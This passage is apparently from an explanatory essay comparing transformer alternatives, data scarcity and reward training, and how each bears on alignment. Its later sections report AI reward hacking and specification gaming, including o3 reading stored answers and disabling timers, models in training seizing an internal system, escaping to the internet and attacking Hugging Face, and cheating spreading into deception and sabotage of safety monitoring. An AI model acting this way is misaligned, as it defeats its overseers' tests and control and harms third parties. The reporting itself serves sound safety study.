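where v and k are the value and key of the current token, and v × k is the table of all products of their entries. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes old entries fade. If γ is 0.9, a token's contribution falls to 35 percent after ten more tokens and to 0.5 percent after fifty. To read from the table, the layer multiplies it by the current query.

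Later versions control the fading better. Some let γ depend on the text, so that the network can keep important material for longer. Others look up what the table already holds under a key and write only the correction. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, does both and also lets some parts of the table fade faster than others, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains. State-space models, such as Mamba, came from control engineering but have very similar update rules. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) replaced attention with the second version of Mamba in an otherwise unchanged model, and found that it came much closer to the accuracy of full attention than plain linear attention did.

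The recurrent layer can use far less memory than a transformer. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, its table has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, which is as many numbers as a transformer stores for 64 tokens. After a million tokens, the transformer stores 256 million numbers per head, while the recurrent layer still stores 16,384. But such a small table cannot hold every detail of a long text.

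Hybrids are designed to combine the strengths of both: most of their layers use a method that needs less compute, and the rest use full attention. The less compute-intensive layers may be recurrent or use sliding-window attention, which compares each token only with the most recent ones, often a few thousand at most.

A standard language model is autoregressive, meaning that it writes from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks and fills in many at a time over several rounds. Developers train it by hiding a random share of the tokens in a text and having the model predict them from the remaining tokens on both sides. Most diffusion language models use a transformer to make these predictions, so they replace left-to-right writing but still use attention.

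| Design | What it can use of the earlier text | How the cost grows with length |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Every token | With the square |
| Sliding window | The most recent tokens | In proportion |
| Recurrent, including linear attention and state-space models | A fixed-size summary | In proportion |
| Hybrid with some full attention | Every token, but only in some layers | With the square, in fewer layers |
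| Diffusion with a transformer | Every token, before and after the blank | With the square, in every round |

### Signs of entrenchment

In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) argue that AI research depends heavily on its own past. Programmers have spent years building software for neural networks, and researchers have developed intuitions about how to make them work. Anyone who tries something else starts without this help, so the switching cost is "extremely high". Each new project on the leading method also makes the next one easier.

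Fishman and Hancox-Li give an example from image recognition, where transformers overtook an older design called the convolutional network. When researchers added some of the newer engineering improvements to convolutional networks, these networks became competitive with transformers again on large sets of images. So some of the transformer's lead had come from the effort people put into it. But the example also shows that a neglected neural network can catch up fairly quickly. The argument that switching is hard is stronger for methods outside neural networks, such as the Bayesian image classifier that Fishman and Hancox-Li imagine, which would need new software and skills.

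Two large studies have tried to measure whether AI research is narrowing. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints published up to August 2020 and used a statistical model to sort them by topic. Two of its three measures of diversity rose strongly after 2012, when neural networks took off, and stagnated from 2017. The third, which ignores how many papers each topic has, levelled off at a different time. So neural networks at first made AI research more varied, and by 2020 the field had stopped broadening but had not clearly narrowed.

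Klinger and colleagues also found that papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than others. Companies concentrated on neural networks and the computing behind them, while universities did more work on medicine and ethics. This matters because companies were about ten times as prominent in AI as in other research on the same server. Size and prestige may matter too, since research from MIT, Stanford and Berkeley was among the narrowest after adjusting for their number of papers. These estimates are very uncertain, however.

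In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took ten characteristic keywords from each abstract and measured how unevenly the field used them. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for almost all uses. The coefficient was flat until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years.

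Lu and colleagues also assigned each researcher to AI, systems or theory for every year in which they published. Of 918,862 moves between these subfields, 53.81 percent ended in AI. The other moves include all departures from AI, so AI had at least 70,000 more arrivals than departures. However, the data cover the whole period since 1990, and AI gained researchers in every year, including the decades before the transformer existed.

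Lu and colleagues infer from the timing that the transformer caused the narrowing, but their study does not establish this, because investment and computing power also grew quickly after 2017. AI's share of the papers rose from 40 to over 55 percent in those years, which would make AI keywords more dominant even if AI research stayed as varied as before. Papers on Mamba or diffusion also count as AI, so the figures are weak evidence about the transformer's rivals.

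Their boldest claim is that each breakthrough exhausts the supply of new ideas faster than the last. To measure this, they count a noun as an idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead once it has been below that level for three years. This method would count an old method with a new name as a new idea but miss a new combination of familiar words. They got similar results using phrases instead of single nouns, which helps capture new combinations but doesn't stop renamed methods from counting as new.

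Taken together, the studies show that AI researchers crowd into popular areas. They don't measure how much it costs to leave one.

### How quickly developers have switched

The transformer's rise suggests that switching architectures can be easy, even when the older one has a head start in software and experience. Recurrent networks had only just become standard in machine translation when the transformer appeared. Google Translate switched to them in 2016, and by 2020 Google had replaced the half of the system that reads the original sentence with a transformer. It kept a recurrent network to write the translation because that was faster. By 2022, Fishman and Hancox-Li found transformers at the top of most rankings for language and at or near the top for image and speech recognition.

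Since 2025, developers have started to move partly back towards recurrence. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, an experimental hybrid released in October 2025, uses a recurrent layer called Kimi Delta Attention in three out of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. This cuts the computation that grows with the square of the text's length by about three quarters. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has the same three-to-one pattern with a different recurrent layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

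Nine months after Kimi Linear, Moonshot used that model's new type of layer in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Kimi (2026) describes it as the first model of that size whose weights anyone can download. On many tests, it scored just below the best American models of the time. Alibaba has also continued to develop hybrids. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that a hybrid with 125 billion weights beats its 397-billion-weight predecessor on eight of fourteen tests. Alibaba also changed several other things in the new model, so the recurrent layers may explain only part of the improvement.

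These companies replaced one component and kept their text, chips and most of their training methods. In terms of Arthur's model, they kept most of the bonus that earlier adopters had built up. The same was largely true when transformers replaced recurrent networks, a change that also took only a few years.

Developers can sometimes switch architectures without training a new model from scratch. In 2024, Junxiong Wang and colleagues converted Meta's Llama 3, a transformer with 8 billion weights, into a hybrid with Mamba layers. They reused the weights of the attention layers and trained the hybrid to imitate the original. This took about 20 billion tokens, little more than 0.1 percent of the roughly 15 trillion used to train the original. In 2025, the RADLADS project converted transformers from Alibaba's Qwen family into models with no full attention at all, using at most 700 million tokens,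 less than 0.005 percent of the amount used in the original training. Converting the largest model, with 72 billion weights, cost under $2,000.

If the converted model is as good as the original, a conversion that takes so little training is strong evidence against architectural lock-in. It is weaker evidence that the rival architecture could have succeeded on its own, because the converted model copies abilities that a transformer learned first. Kimi K3 is better evidence on that point, although it too keeps some full attention.

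### Why MiniMax went back

The Chinese company MiniMax moved in the opposite direction. Its first large models were hybrids that used linear attention in most layers, but in October 2025 it released M2, which uses full attention throughout. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gave three main reasons for the change in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The first was quality. The earlier hybrid had looked as good as a full transformer on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it proved worse at problems that require several steps of reasoning. MiniMax then developed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it did well on them, but Sun could not be sure that the tests would still be reliable for larger models.

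The second was the computing power needed to compare designs. Harder tasks need far more of it before a difference between two designs can be distinguished from chance, and some problems appear only in very large models. The third was immature software. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding errors, and MiniMax lacked good ways to combine it with common shortcuts, such as reusing stored work when two conversations begin with the same text. Sun thought all these software problems could be solved.

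MiniMax had also tried to convert M2 into a hybrid with sliding-window attention. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company continued training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. M2's pretraining took 29.2 trillion, so the attempts used very roughly 1 to 10 percent as many, far more than the conversions that needed little training. The converted models did well on short texts and poorly on long ones.

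| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Repairing real software, after further training | 54.7 | 50.2 |

Sun's explanation is that some attention heads learn early in pretraining to find and copy information from far back in the text, and that later training can hardly change this. Engineers could leave those heads alone, but they would first have to find them all. If Sun is right, the conversions may do damage that short tests miss. The experiment is weaker evidence about hybrids that use sliding windows from the start. Xiaomi trained one of those, and its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that such hybrids matched or beat full attention after a small change that lets a head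 ignore all the tokens in its window. Sun had already denied that the lack of this change caused MiniMax's trouble, so the two companies still disagree.

Only some of MiniMax's reasons amount to lock-in. If a hybrid reasons less well, a company that rejects it is choosing on merit. But the immaturity of the alternative's software is a direct result of the transformer's popularity, and the software would improve with more users. The cost of testing resembles Cowan's account of reactors, in which one disappointing trial can end a design's chances. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), written by a developer of hybrid models, describes how people online declared efficient attention dead within days of MiniMax's explanation. Kimi K3 showed the following summer that they were wrong. Other companies had kept working on hybrids, and at these prices several of them could afford their own trials.

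MiniMax gave up full attention again in June 2026 with its M3 model. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the new method, which divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens, quickly scores each block for relevance, and applies ordinary attention to the 16 highest-scoring blocks, at most 2,048 tokens. In a model with 109 billion weights, this matched full attention on standard tests and cut the computation for attention by a factor of 28 for a text of a million tokens. Lai and colleagues also report that a trained transformer can be converted to this method with almost no loss.

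MiniMax chose this approach partly because it reuses as much existing software and hardware as possible. This looks like a mild form of lock-in. The transformer's popularity did not stop MiniMax from switching to an alternative, but it favoured the one closest to what the company already had.

### Money for the alternatives

Investors have given significant sums to several companies that set out to develop alternatives to the transformer. Liquid AI, which grew out of research at MIT on a new kind of recurrent network, raised $250 million in December 2024. Cartesia, whose founders include an inventor of Mamba, announced $100 million in October 2025. Inception, which builds diffusion language models, raised $50 million the following month. By comparison, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025.

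On these figures, the specialists have about one percent as much money as one leading company. That comparison probably understates the support for alternatives, because the largest hybrids have come from Alibaba and Moonshot, which also build ordinary transformers. A company that already has the text and the chips can test a new layer much more cheaply than a newcomer can. The specialists have also moved towards the mainstream. Liquid AI's second generation of models, from 2025, combines short convolutions with ordinary attention layers.

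### What happens when text is scarce

All these designs won or lost while text was so plentiful that a model usually saw each token only once in training. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when text is scarce and a model has to train on it repeatedly. They trained 100 standard and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens, for up to 800 passes over the data. Both kinds used the same type of transformer, so the experiment compares training methods rather than architectures.

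A model's loss is lower when it predicts text better. After one pass through 100 million tokens, the standard model had a loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model 10.65. The best standard model reached 3.71 after 50 passes, but with more passes standard models began to memorise the text and got worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no sign of memorising. A loss of 3.71 corresponds to choosing among about 41 equally likely tokens, and 3.55 to about 35.

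Prabhudesai and colleagues describe the value of rereading with a formula. If a model makes E passes over a text, they are worth as much as

1 + R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))

passes over fresh text of the same length. R measures how well the model copes with repetition, and they estimate it at about 32 for standard models and 513 for diffusion models. A hundred passes are then worth about 31 fresh ones for a standard model and 91 for a diffusion model.

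Diffusion models need a lot of computing power to benefit from this. In the experiments, the computing power they needed to catch up grew with the number of tokens to the power of 2.17, so ten times as much text required about 150 times as much computing power. If that formula held for the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, diffusion models would need more than 100,000 times the computing power that Meta used for the largest Llama 3 model. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the range of the experiments.

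*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a check on the formula with much more text. Its diffusion model overtook a standard one on 10 billion tokens of program code, using about a seventieth of the computing power the formula predicts. Even if the same correction applied to Llama 3, overtaking it with diffusion would take thousands of times the computing power Meta used. Left-to-right training was clearly the better choice when text was plentiful.

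However, these comparisons may have put the standard models at a disadvantage by using too little weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step and so makes memorising harder. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with models of 257 million weights and 100 million tokens of text. With the usual weak weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the standard model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. This second result is effectively a tie, because the diffusion figure is only an upper limit on that model's loss.

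*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also concluded that standard models can match diffusion if developers use such measures, and attributed diffusion's advantage mainly to randomly hiding tokens. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise helped standard models but did not close the gap. Xu and colleagues tuned the weight decay, the number of passes and the learning rate together, so theirs is the fairer test of what a standard model can do, though it covers only small models and little text.

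Other researchers are now copying the useful part of diffusion into standard training. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 75 million tokens. With standard training, its loss was lowest after 16 passes through the data, at 4.015. The loss fell to 3.805 when they replaced some tokens with random ones, reversed some texts and sometimes had the model predict a token further ahead. They preferred this to adopting diffusion, partly because developers have built their training and operating software around predicting the next token.

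These experiments are the most direct evidence for the conjecture's first claim, because changing only the amount of text changed which method performed better under the usual settings. They also show how developers can keep the leading method competitive when conditions change by adding features of its rival, much as designers of light water reactors adopted passive cooling. If fresh human text runs short in the next few years, as some researchers expect, developers may adjust left-to-right training and never switch methods.

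### Are the rivals easier to understand?

None of this would matter much for alignment if the rivals were just as hard to interpret as the transformer. Their designers were mostly trying to save computing power or memory, so any gain in interpretability would be accidental.

With full attention, researchers can see how much weight each head gives from one token to every earlier token, and so trace where a piece of information came from. The weights don't explain everything, because the values may already mix information from several tokens. A recurrent layer combines the earlier text into one table, which makes it harder to trace an entry back to particular tokens. But everything the layer retains is in that table, so researchers know where to look.

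The tools carry over surprisingly well. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose applied three methods developed for transformers to Mamba and another recurrent design, RWKV. One method changes a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal numbers, another reads its provisional predictions from the middle layers, and the third looks for signs that a model has the right answer internally even when it gives a wrong one. All three largely worked. The same year, Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau found they could locate and edit individual facts in Mamba much as others had done in transformers, although tracing how information moved between tokens was harder.

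Understanding hybrids takes some new work. A few of the internal numbers in a transformer are often vastly larger than the rest, which can affect how engineers compress the model and how researchers interpret it. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* reports that these numbers follow a different pattern in hybrids, spiking just before the attention layers and plateauing between the spikes. Researchers could misinterpret a hybrid if they assumed that it works like a transformer throughout.

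Diffusion models may be harder to interpret. In a standard model, a token's internal numbers stay the same once the model has processed it, because later text cannot affect them. A diffusion model normally recalculates these numbers for the whole text in every round, and each blank can influence every other, so there is much more to trace. However, it also produces visible drafts, which people may be able to check or correct before the text is finished.

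So the evidence gives little reason to think the transformer has kept out a safer design. Fishman and Hancox-Li warned that using one architecture for everything makes systems more opaque, but their main reasons were that developers stop building human-readable features by hand and combine several kinds of data in one model. A recurrent or diffusion model trained in the same way would have both problems. Some recurrent designs could be even more opaque if they let a model do more of its reasoning in hidden numbers and less in words.

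Interpretability research also has increasing returns, because each discovery makes the next one easier. Most of the tools and published findings are about transformers, and most trained researchers specialize in them. That gives safety researchers a reason to prefer the transformer even if another design would be equally easy to study from scratch. This head start also makes it hard to compare the designs fairly.

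## Learning from human text and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning differs more from today's language models than the transformer's rivals do, because those rivals learn from the same human text. A program that learns only from reward needs no human examples, and DeepMind became famous in the 2010s for game-playing programs that relied mostly on this method. If there had been less text on the web, AI companies might well have kept building on those programs. Abundant data may therefore have led the field towards systems that are easier to align, which is the opposite of the conjecture.

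### One question, two ways of learning

Suppose a customer asks when a late parcel will arrive, and the true answer is in three days. In old transcripts, 90 percent of human agents give that answer, while 10 percent falsely promise delivery tomorrow. Customers rate the chat as soon as it ends, giving the true answer an average of 2 stars and the false one 5.

A model that learns by prediction assigns a probability to each reply. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the reply the human agent actually wrote. If p is the probability of the true answer, the average loss is

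−0.9 × ln(p) − 0.1 × ln(1 − p).

The loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when p is 0.9. A model that gave the true answer 99 percent of the time would have a higher loss, 0.47. Training a model to predict the agents' answers therefore teaches it to lie one time in ten, as they do.

A model that learns from the ratings gets an average reward of 2p + 5(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0. It therefore ends up promising that every parcel will arrive tomorrow, even though nobody asked it to lie.

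Developers often combine the two methods. They train the pretrained model on reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. If β is the strength of the penalty, the model scores highest when each reply's original probability is multiplied by e^(reward/β) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With β at 3, the probability of the false promise rises from 10 to 23 percent. It reaches 69 percent with β at 1 and 98 percent with β at 0.5. The penalty also makes the model less likely to learn tricks that no human agent used, such as entering the five stars itself, because they start with a probability close to zero. The human starting point matters less as the penalty gets weaker and training gets longer.

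### Why text may have helped

Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed case for training on human text. In pretraining, each word a person wrote makes the model more likely to write that word in the same context. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and points out that people do not learn this way. Someone who sees a neighbour skateboarding may or may not want to try it, whereas pretraining directly trains the model to imitate what people wrote, including the habits their writing reflects. People in texts who act kindly are usually not plotting anything, so a model that continues such texts mostly stays kind too.

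Byrnes uses invented but plausible numbers to illustrate how much of a model's ability comes from imitation. A network with random weights might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of some difficult theorem. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 percent, training on human preferences to 1 percent, and training on problems with checkable answers to 30 percent. The last two stages make the model useful, but pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement. On this view, reward mostly selects among behaviours that the model already learned from people.

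Training on text also lets people give a system instructions in ordinary language. In a well-known early failure, a program that earned points in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. The program had no concept of a race, and its designers could convey what they wanted only through the score. A language model has already learned that concept from text. The essay *Success without dignity* suggests that pretraining could give an AI system the idea of doing what its supervisor hopes for, in the sense most people would mean. It adds that the same system would learn the idea of fooling the supervisor.

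### What else comes with the text

Nobody can check everything a model learns this way. The training text for Llama 3 was about 11 trillion words long, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need around 375,000 working years to read it. The text includes fraud, abuse and decades of fiction about machines attacking the people who made them.

Imitation may also be shallow. A model that writes like a considerate person in familiar situations may behave differently in unfamiliar ones, and users regularly find prompts that bypass safety training. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can undo safety training within a few hundred steps.

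Two experiments changed the training text to see what difference it made. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning facts relevant to biological weapons. They searched the training documents for a list of technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the total, were kept without further checks. A small classifier then read the rest and removed the dangerous ones, using less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version removed every document with two or more of the terms.

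The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering greatly reduced their knowledge of the dangerous topics with no visible loss elsewhere. The models remained resistant to learning the missing material even when the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of it, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example from a web search.

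O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering training data works as well for behaviour as it does for dangerous knowledge. A developer can remove the few documents that explain how to modify a particular virus, but rudeness and dishonesty appear throughout human text. Other researchers had also found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour directly by changing how the training text described AI. They pretrained models of the same size on four versions of the text. One had nearly all discussion of AI removed. In two others, about 1 percent of the text consisted of new documents, written by language models, in which an AI system faced a temptation and either gave in or resisted. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two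 actions in thousands of scenarios, for example whether to make its successor loyal to itself or to its developers. The scenarios were divided into two sets, and the new documents covered the situations in only one of them.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
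| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

So ordinary writing about AI made the models worse, but adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. The effect also outlasted the developers' usual fine-tuning. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fine-tuned model that had trained on the good stories made bad choices 9 percent of the time on the first set, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on unchanged text. Surprisingly, after fine-tuning, the model trained on the bad stories also did better than the one trained on unchanged text, perhaps because fine-tuning can more easily correct behaviour that a model has seen clearly.

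The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and good answers there do not guarantee good conduct in a long task. Tice and colleagues also did not follow pretraining with the heavy reward training that companies now use. Still, the experiment shows that developers can influence a model's conduct by changing its training text, an option they lack if they rely on reward alone. Adding the good stories lowered average performance on ordinary tests by at most 4 percentage points, and adding them only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

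### How much text is left

Any advantage from human text depends on how long text remains the main source of ability. The best-known forecasts of when text will run out come from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In a revised forecast, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often a model can usefully reread it. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

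MiniMax's M2 used about a tenth of that stock in 2025. If training sets doubled every year, they would use all of it in just over three years. The limit is therefore close, but it applies only to growth, since the existing text will not disappear.

Developers can respond by buying private text, using video and other kinds of data, or getting more out of each token, for example with the techniques from diffusion models. They can also have models write new text. This synthetic data gives developers more control over content, as with the stories in *Alignment Pretraining*, but it can amplify oddities. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI rewarded a model for a "nerdy" personality, and the scoring system happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then trained later models on some of that model's replies, and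 they kept bringing up goblins too.

The other response is more reinforcement learning. *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (2025) notes that fast simulators let a system gather vast experience before it is deployed. A computer can play millions of games overnight, and it can check millions of proofs or run millions of programs. Outside such areas, a system can still gather plenty of experience, but little of it comes with a score. An AI office assistant can take thousands of actions a day, but *Echo* (2026) points out that no automatic test shows whether they achieved what the user wanted.

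### The "Era of Experience"

Some researchers think that learning from experience should replace learning from human text rather than supplement it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will reach superhuman ability mainly by learning from what happens when they act. David Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates their central argument that data has to keep improving as the agent improves, and that only the agent's own experience can provide such data. For example, a program that copies games between club players learns to play like a club player, while one that plays against itself faces a stronger opponent whenever it improves.

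Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable results in the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, these might be heart rate, sleep and steps walked. In case the measures are badly chosen, Silver and Sutton propose that the system adjust the reward when users show that they are unhappy. This could work for mistakes that people notice and can reverse, but it offers less protection against a system that hides the problem or does something permanent before anyone objects.

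Both authors have since founded companies. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, a European record for a first funding round, according to *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (中财网, 2026). That is more than four times what Liquid AI raised for its alternative to the transformer. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. The company will use Nvidia graphics processors rented from Google, according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026), so this rival to language models does not need a different kind of chip from the one that made them possible.

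Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. They reject synthetic data as "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. In a talk that month, Sutton argued that a superintelligence has to free itself completely from human preconceptions and find things out for itself, as a baby does (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). In his design, the agent sets its own subproblems and learns a skill for solving each one. He admitted that nobody can build it yet and that general AI may take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

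If human concepts make language models relatively easy to direct, Sutton's plan deliberately removes that safety advantage. But neither company has yet shown a general system that learned without human text. The evidence about reward comes from language models that had extensive reward training after pretraining.

### Cheating in models that train on rewards

That evidence is discouraging. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, gave OpenAI's o3 model programming and research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3 sometimes manipulated the scoring instead of doing the work. When asked to write a fast program, it searched the computer's memory for the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out, returned that, and disabled the timer. On one large set of tasks o3 cheated in only 0.7 percent of runs, but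 on one task where it could see all the scoring code, it eventually cheated in every run.

Unlike the boat program, o3 could apparently tell that it was cheating. When METR asked it ten times whether its plan to take the stored answer was what the user intended, it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling it not to cheat made hardly any difference. It planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs without a warning, 16 when asked not to cheat, and 19 when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. The model had learned the concept of cheating from human text without learning a sufficient reason to avoid it.

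Two studies from May 2026 tested whether reward training is responsible. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, each pair consisting of one model from before reward training and one from after. The later model cheated more in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. On average, cheating rose by 301 percent in coding tasks and by 43 percent in other tasks. The larger rise in coding tasks is consistent with reward training being the cause, because much of that training used code.

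*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares two models that DeepSeek built on the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mostly from examples, cheated in 0.6 percent of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which then learned from reward alone, cheated in 13.9 percent. R1-Zero's lack of examples may explain part of the gap. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, so how often a model cheats depends heavily on how developers apply reinforcement learning. However, models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder ones.

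Training on labelled data can also produce such shortcuts. Rogero cites a study in which researchers trained a network to recognise pneumonia from labelled X-rays. The network learned to recognise which hospital had taken each X-ray, because some hospitals had more cases, and it did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Any method that optimises a measure can exploit its flaws, but reinforcement learning makes this worse because the system searches for whatever raises the score.

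Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also collects more recent measurements. Yudkowsky founded the institute, which has long warned about AI, and these are striking cases rather than a representative sample. In one test in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts. In June, the software company Cursor checked 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a well-known programming test and judged that 63 percent of the successful ones had looked up a known solution. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on one of METR's sets of tasks. Another group found flagrant or highly consequential misbehaviour in nearly 2 percent of real conversations between programmers and AI.

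The most serious case came in July 2026. For two months, OpenAI models in training had exploited an internal software system to pass messages to one another, and had later gained administrator control of it. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed, closed the security gaps and continued training. Days later the models found another way in, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to find a way to cheat on their tests.

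It is less clear whether the problem grows with ability. Rogero compares three studies. Two found that more capable models generally cheat more, though each found exceptions among one company's models. The third found that more capable models cheat less.

### From cheating to sabotage

Learning to cheat on programming tests can lead a model to misbehave in more harmful ways. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks like those in the company's own training. According to Rogero's summary of the study, the model also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Anthropic then trained it on human feedback, which removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

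The remedy that worked best was to tell the model during training that exploiting the scoring is allowed, which Anthropic calls inoculation prompting. The model still cheats, but it shows much less of the other misbehaviour. Researchers don't fully understand why this works. A plausible explanation is that human writing links cheating with other kinds of dishonesty, so rewarding a model for forbidden cheating would strengthen those too. Cheating with permission is more like bluffing at poker, which the rules allow, so rewarding it would not have the same effect. If this is right, concepts learned from human text can also spread harm, because a program that knew nothing about people would have learned only to exploit the scoring.

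Inoculation is imperfect, and later work found that common remedies of this kind can leave the misbehaviour dormant until something in the context triggers it. Preventing the cheating is safer where possible. Thaman made the tasks harder to exploit, for instance by removing a folder that contained the answers, and cheating fell from about 6.5 percent of runs to 0.8 percent without reducing honest successes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that letting a model give up, or forbidding specific exploits, also helped considerably, but none of these measures eliminated cheating. Penalising a model when a monitor catches it cheating is riskier, because the model may learn to hide it.

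These measures all require someone to know what cheating looks like. That is feasible for a test with a folder of answers, but much harder for a research project whose results nobody can easily check.

### Byrnes on a later, brain-like paradigm

Byrnes accepts that today's language models are mostly not scheming against anyone, but he thinks reward training is gradually removing the reason they aren't. In his account, pretraining produces a mixture of real niceness, niceness that would end if the model had a chance to betray people, and incoherence. Human text contains much more of the first kind of niceness than the second. Training on human preferences removes the incoherence but does not separate the two kinds of niceness, because they look the same. Training for success at difficult tasks then favours whatever works, including deceit.

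He worries more about a paradigm that does not exist yet. He expects researchers to discover how the brain learns and to build AI that works in a similar way. Such a system would model the world, make plans, and judge them by what had brought reward in the past. It would be more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned games without being told the rules, than like a chatbot.

Byrnes explains the difference with the example of a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts would learn that queues lead to ice cream and that Ahmed wants some, but this would not make the observer want to queue or care whether Ahmed gets any. Most people do care a little, because they have innate drives to fit in and to sympathise. A brain-like AI would lack these drives unless its programmers wrote them into the reward, and nobody knows how. Watching people would teach it how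 they behave and how to manipulate them, but would not make it behave like them.

The usual safeguards would not work for a brain-like system either. Developers can penalise a language model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour because that behaviour is already competent. A brain-like system would start with no competent behaviour, so reward would have to create all of it, and the same penalty would only keep the system useless. It would also keep learning after release, so a test result might not hold a month later. If people punish bad behaviour only when they see it, the reward fits "don't get caught" as well as it fits "don't do bad things".

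Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He thinks programmers will be able to choose the system's basic drives directly. He also thinks some reward function can produce compassion, because the human brain's does, and he is looking for it.

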